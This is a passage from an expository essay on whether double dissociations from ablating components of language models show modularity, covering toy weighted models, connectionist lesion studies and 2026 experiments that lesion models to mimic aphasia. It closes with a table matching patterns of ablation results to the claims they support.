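Let a model have two parts, x and y, each with strength 1 when intact, and let its scores on two tasks be

A = 0.7x + 0.3y

B = 0.3x + 0.7y

Removing a part sets its strength to 0:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| x removed | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| y removed | 0.7 | 0.3 |

This is a crossed double dissociation, and also a reversed association, because removing either part lowers both scores. The proof correctly rules out a single resource, but both tasks use both parts, so neither part is a module for A or for B.

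The weights don't have to be this uneven for the scores to cross. If the larger weight is w and the smaller is 1 − w, removing x leaves A at 1 − w and B at w, so the pattern crosses whenever w is above one half. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the scores still cross, at 0.49 and 0.51, although the two tasks use the parts almost identically. How much each task loses when the other task's part is removed is therefore more informative than whether the pattern crosses. That unintended loss is 1 − w, which is 0.3 in the earlier example and would be 0 if the parts were fully dedicated.

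Measuring only accuracy can hide the unintended loss. Suppose the model answers correctly whenever its internal score for a task is above 0.5. Removing x then takes accuracy on A from 100% to 0% and leaves accuracy on B at 100%, while removing y takes accuracy on B to 0% and leaves A at 100%. This looks like a perfect double dissociation, although 30% of each task's score came from the other part. Reporting only accuracy can therefore overstate how cleanly two functions separate. A graded measure such as the logit difference would reveal the loss.

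Saha and colleagues' index would be 0.4 (0.7 − 0.3) for this example on the graded scores and 1 on accuracy. It was only 0.28 for their motion and colour networks, even though they separated the tasks much more cleanly. Accuracy in those networks could fall by only 37 points before it reached chance, so the index could not have been much higher than 0.37. Comparing such values across studies requires dividing each by the largest possible loss.

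Shallice listed other non-modular systems that can produce double dissociations when damaged, including overlapping processing regions, coupled systems and topographic maps. In a map of the visual field, for example, damage at one end might impair reading on the left of a page and damage at the other end might impair reading on the right, even though the map is one continuous structure that does the same job everywhere.

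### Recall and reasoning again

Subtracting the control's 2% from the other losses that Fartale and colleagues report leaves these changes:

| Ablation | Recall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall circuit | −13 | 0 |
| Reasoning circuit | −1 | −12 |

The results cross, with each ablation mainly impairing a different task. The reported spread is 3 points on the recall loss and 4 on the reasoning loss, so noise alone probably doesn't explain the crossing, though the 1-point loss of recall is too small to distinguish from zero. If the results hold up in a larger test, the two tasks don't depend on a single resource.

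They leave the location of most of both capacities open. Suppose the model has a recall part x, a reasoning part y and a large remainder z:

Recall = 0.13x + 0.01y + 0.86z

Reasoning = 0.12y + 0.88z

Removing x and then y from this imaginary model reproduces every number in the table, even though 86% of its recall and 88% of its reasoning come from the same components. A model with two separate systems, each only partly captured by the ablated circuit, would produce the same numbers. Distinguishing between these models would require removing far more of each capacity, or finding and ablating z.

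### Double dissociations from one network

The imaginary models show what is possible, and connectionist research has produced the same result in trained networks. *Double dissociation without modularity* (Plaut, 1995) describes a network that pronounces written words by way of their meaning. It had learned both concrete words, such as "chair", and abstract ones, such as "truth", without separate components for the two kinds. Some lesions nevertheless impaired abstract words more, and others impaired concrete words more. Patients show both patterns, which on the traditional reading would be evidence for two stores of meaning.

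As *Commentary on Thomas* explains, concrete words had more semantic features in the network than abstract words. The network's recurrent connections, which feed the activity of the meaning units back into them, could use those extra features to settle on the right meaning, so concrete words depended less on the feed-forward connections from the spelling. Lesions to the feed-forward connections therefore hurt abstract words more, and lesions to the recurrent connections hurt concrete words more. This trained network is like the weighted example, because every word uses both sets of connections and words differ in how much they rely on each.

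Plaut allows that the network has some functional specialisation, but argues that it doesn't correspond in any obvious way to the network's structure, as theories of modules assume it does. He also compared many lesions of the same size and found that their effects varied, and that random damage to the same set of connections could produce either deficit. This variation raises doubts about conclusions from single patients.

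Juola and Plunkett (2000) take the argument from variation further in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*. They built a network with a single route and a single mechanism, found apparent double dissociations, and attributed them to the tails of the bell curve of the network's performance. The same can happen in ablation studies. Suppose tasks A and B have 30 questions each, and 1,000 different ablations each leave a model with a 50% chance of answering any question correctly. By luck alone, about 26 of the models will get at least eight fewer questions right on task A than on task B, and about 26 will do the reverse. A researcher who searches through many ablations and reports the best example of each will be reporting a double dissociation that arose by chance. Testing the two chosen ablations on new questions would reveal this.

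Lesions can also fail to reveal modules that exist. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* reports a case study of systematic lesions to a simple electrical system, and argues that double dissociations in a modular system typically don't reveal its modules. For example, if every task uses the same two modules in sequence, destroying either module stops every task, so the tasks never dissociate.

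### One transistor, one game

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a system that engineers fully understand, the MOS 6502 processor found in early home computers and game consoles. They simulated the chip and treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. They then disabled the transistors one at a time and checked which games still started.

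Some transistors were necessary for only one of the three games, but they were not specialized for that game. Each transistor does a small part of some elementary operation, such as adding two numbers. One game can fail alone because it uses an operation in a way that the other two do not, and a fourth game that used the operation in the same way would fail too. A neuroscientist who found the equivalent in a brain might mistakenly conclude that one region was specialized for one task.

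A component can look dedicated to one task only because researchers tested few others. For example, one head in Llama 3.2 3B attends to names in IOI sentences and to digits in addition problems, so it could look dedicated to either task if researchers tested only that one.

### How defenders of the inference reply

Bullinaria doubts that Plaut's network is a real counterexample. He and Chater concluded in 1995 that damage to a sufficiently large, fully distributed network, in which all units contribute to all items, can produce only single dissociations. Earlier reports of double dissociations came from very small networks, where single neurons acted as modules. Bullinaria thinks Plaut's result differs from the 1995 conclusion more in terminology than in substance. Presumably he means that two sets of connections with different roles are already a division of labour, whether or not one calls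 them modules.

That reply preserves a weak version of the inference. A double dissociation would still show, as the proof does, that different parts of a system matter to different degrees for the two tasks, but not that either part does only one job. Bullinaria also found an exception to his own rule. Irregular but common words, such as "have", and regular but rare words can dissociate in both directions after damage that is spread across a whole network with no modules. Frequency strengthens the first kind of word, and consistency with other words strengthens the second. Tasks for language models often differ in both respects too, so researchers would need to match them on how common the relevant text was in training.

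Other defenders give up the claim that a double dissociation proves anything by itself. They treat it as evidence that supports separate modules to the extent that modules explain the data better than the alternatives do. Few critics would object. Chater writes that researchers must consider each pattern of deficits on its merits, alongside other evidence. He allows that even a single dissociation can be informative, because some connectionist models of reading cannot easily explain patients who read whole words well but not invented ones.

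On this view, ablation research on language models has an advantage over neuropsychology. Neurologists work with whatever injuries their patients have, while experimenters can ablate the same model thousands of times, vary the amount of damage, test any number of tasks and restore single components. This lets them directly test most of the rival explanations, including difficulty, noise and shared parts.

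### Aphasia in language models

Several studies from 2026 return to aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, where the comparison with patients began. If language models divided language the way Broca's and Wernicke's patients suggest the brain does, different lesions should produce different syndromes.

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, tested this on five models with about a billion parameters each. They zeroed 25% to 100% of the weights in one matrix of one layer, either in the attention heads or in the MLP block, and collected 112,426 outputs from the damaged models. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked each output for 21 symptoms taken from a clinical test, such as unclear meaning or missing function words. The researchers scored 6,000 texts by people with and without aphasia the same way.

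Damage to attention and damage to MLP blocks produced slightly different mixtures of symptoms. At least one symptom appeared in 56.8% of outputs after attention lesions and 59.4% after MLP lesions. The two full symptom profiles were 3.73 percentage points apart, or 8.05 when the lesion removed the whole matrix. MLP lesions more often caused vague or off-topic text, while attention lesions more often caused problems with fluency and sound. Both kinds of lesion caused both kinds of problem, so the results show differences of degree rather than a clean dissociation.

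The models' symptoms also failed to cluster as human symptoms do:

| | People | Lesioned models |
|---|---|---|
| Texts with unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Texts with repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Pairs of symptoms that tend to occur together | 33 | 3 |
| Texts that fit a classical syndrome | 50 of 306 | 0 of 255 |

Always choosing the most probable next token encourages repetition, which accounts for part of the excess of loops. Roll and colleagues found that some lesions resemble some types of aphasia more than others, but they conclude that the differences from human aphasia far outweigh these resemblances, and that aphasic syndromes reflect how the human brain in particular is organised.

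*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searches for lesions that cause a chosen type of aphasia. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people retelling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a sandwich. The classifier distinguishes Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, milder aphasias, healthy speech and the garbled text that damaged models often produce. For each model and task, the researchers ranked attention heads by how far removing each one pushed the model's answer towards the target type. They zeroed heads in that order until the classifier gave the target a probability above 0.5, then restored every head that wasn't needed for the effect.

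The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target across 11 models. Zeroing 101 heads in Llama-2-13B-chat, for instance, reduced its Cinderella story to broken fragments, although the model still confirmed that it knew the story. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* describes the language functions as successfully isolated to discrete circuits, but its own results count against this in three ways:

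- **The lesions overlapped.** For the same model and task, the Broca and Wernicke lesions shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion. The number of shared heads was three times what chance would produce.
- **Single heads rarely favoured one type.** A head whose removal made the text more Broca-like usually made it more Wernicke-like too, with a median rank correlation of 0.93.
- **The type didn't carry over.** On prompts other than the one used in the search, the lesioned models produced the intended type in only 1 of 184 answers.

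The correlation of 0.93 is close to what a single shared resource would produce, although the classifier may raise both probabilities whenever a text departs from healthy speech. The lesioned models also did worse on other tests. They answered a median of 4 of 15 short comprehension and repetition questions correctly, compared with 8.5 for the intact models, and gave lower probabilities to correct answers about world history and general facts. The lesions therefore impaired language in general, and the resemblance to a particular aphasia was mostly limited to one answer to one prompt.

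The same researchers had more success steering the intact models. For each type of aphasia, they steered with the difference between a model's average activations on patients' speech and on healthy speech. On new prompts, the classifier labeled 67 of 153 steered answers as the intended type, compared with 1 of 139 answers from lesioned versions of the same models. The Broca and Wernicke directions were very similar (a median cosine of 0.79 to 0.90 in every model and task), but the small part in which they differed was enough to set the type. This shows that a model can represent the difference between the two ways of speaking, but not that the intact model uses separate parts to produce grammar and meaning.

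Architecture may affect how far the two types separate. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary model, OLMo, with OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model of the same family. They trained copies of each on speech from patients with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia and ranked neurons or experts by how much they contributed to learning it. They then replaced the weights of the top 0.5% to 2% with random values and gave the damaged models a text version of a standard aphasia test.

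Targeted lesions lowered scores more than random lesions of the same size in both models. In OLMo, scores after Broca and Wernicke lesions converged to similarly low levels. In OLMoE, Wernicke lesions lowered scores more, and the gap was widest when 2% of the experts were removed. The researchers take this as a sign that experts separate the two types better than neurons do. But the test gives only one overall score, so a difference between the lesions does not show a double dissociation. That would require separate scores for production and comprehension, with the Broca lesion sparing comprehension and the Wernicke lesion sparing production.

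Even a close match between a damaged model and a patient may reveal little about whether the model has separate parts. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, damaged LLaVA 1.6, an image-and-text model, and had it name the pictures from a standard clinical test. They multiplied the weights attached to randomly chosen units in one layer by random noise. They varied the layer, the share of units and the strength of the noise, which gave 4,000 settings, and ran each with 50 random seeds. For each of 278 stroke patients, they then looked for the run that best matched the patient's numbers of correct answers and of six kinds of error.

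For 97.8% of patients, the best run matched at least six of the seven numbers, to within the variation patients show when they repeat the test. Most of that success comes from searching through 200,000 runs. With only five randomly drawn settings to choose from, the figure was 35%, compared with 26% for artificial profiles that kept the frequency of each kind of error but not the relations between them. Damaging only units chosen for their role in language gave nearly the same match as damaging randomly chosen units. So a model can reproduce a particular patient's error profile without anyone locating a part that corresponds to the patient's injury.

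The main failure is that LLaVA rarely replaces a word with one that sounds similar, which some patients often do. Such errors made up about 38% of responses among the patients in whom they dominated, but never exceeded about 8% in LLaVA, even at the most susceptible layer. Yang and colleagues explain that the model doesn't index words by their sound. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) proposes a method based on such differences. Researchers would compare patients with a model that lacks a known ability by design, such as a text-only model that has never processed speech, instead of damaging a model. Errors that such a model still makes at human rates can't depend on the missing ability. This avoids the problems of replacement values and self-repair, but a model trained without an ability may learn to do the task in a different way, so its errors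 don't show what removing the ability from an existing system would do.

### Patterns and the claims they support

The table applies only to experiments that use a graded score, several random controls of the same size, and new test questions. Without these, even the claims in its middle column are doubtful.

| Pattern of results | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Neither task falls more than under the control | The model can do both tasks without the ablated part | The part is idle in the intact model |
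| Both tasks fall by similar amounts, beyond the control | Both tasks depend on the part | The part does the same job in both |
| Single dissociation: A falls, B does not | A depends on the part, or is more fragile than B | The part serves only A |
| Opposite single dissociations, but one ablation leaves both tasks worse than the other does | The two tasks respond differently to damage | There is more than one resource |
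| Crossed double dissociation with partial losses | No single resource that helps both tasks explains the scores | The tasks have separate modules, or the surviving capacity is divided in the same way |
| Crossed double dissociation in which each task falls to its floor and the other keeps its full score | Each task depends on a part that the other can do without | The parts serve no other tasks |
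| The same clean result across many unrelated tasks and new prompts | Ablating each part isolates its function among the abilities tested | The part is the only place where the model could carry out that function after retraining |
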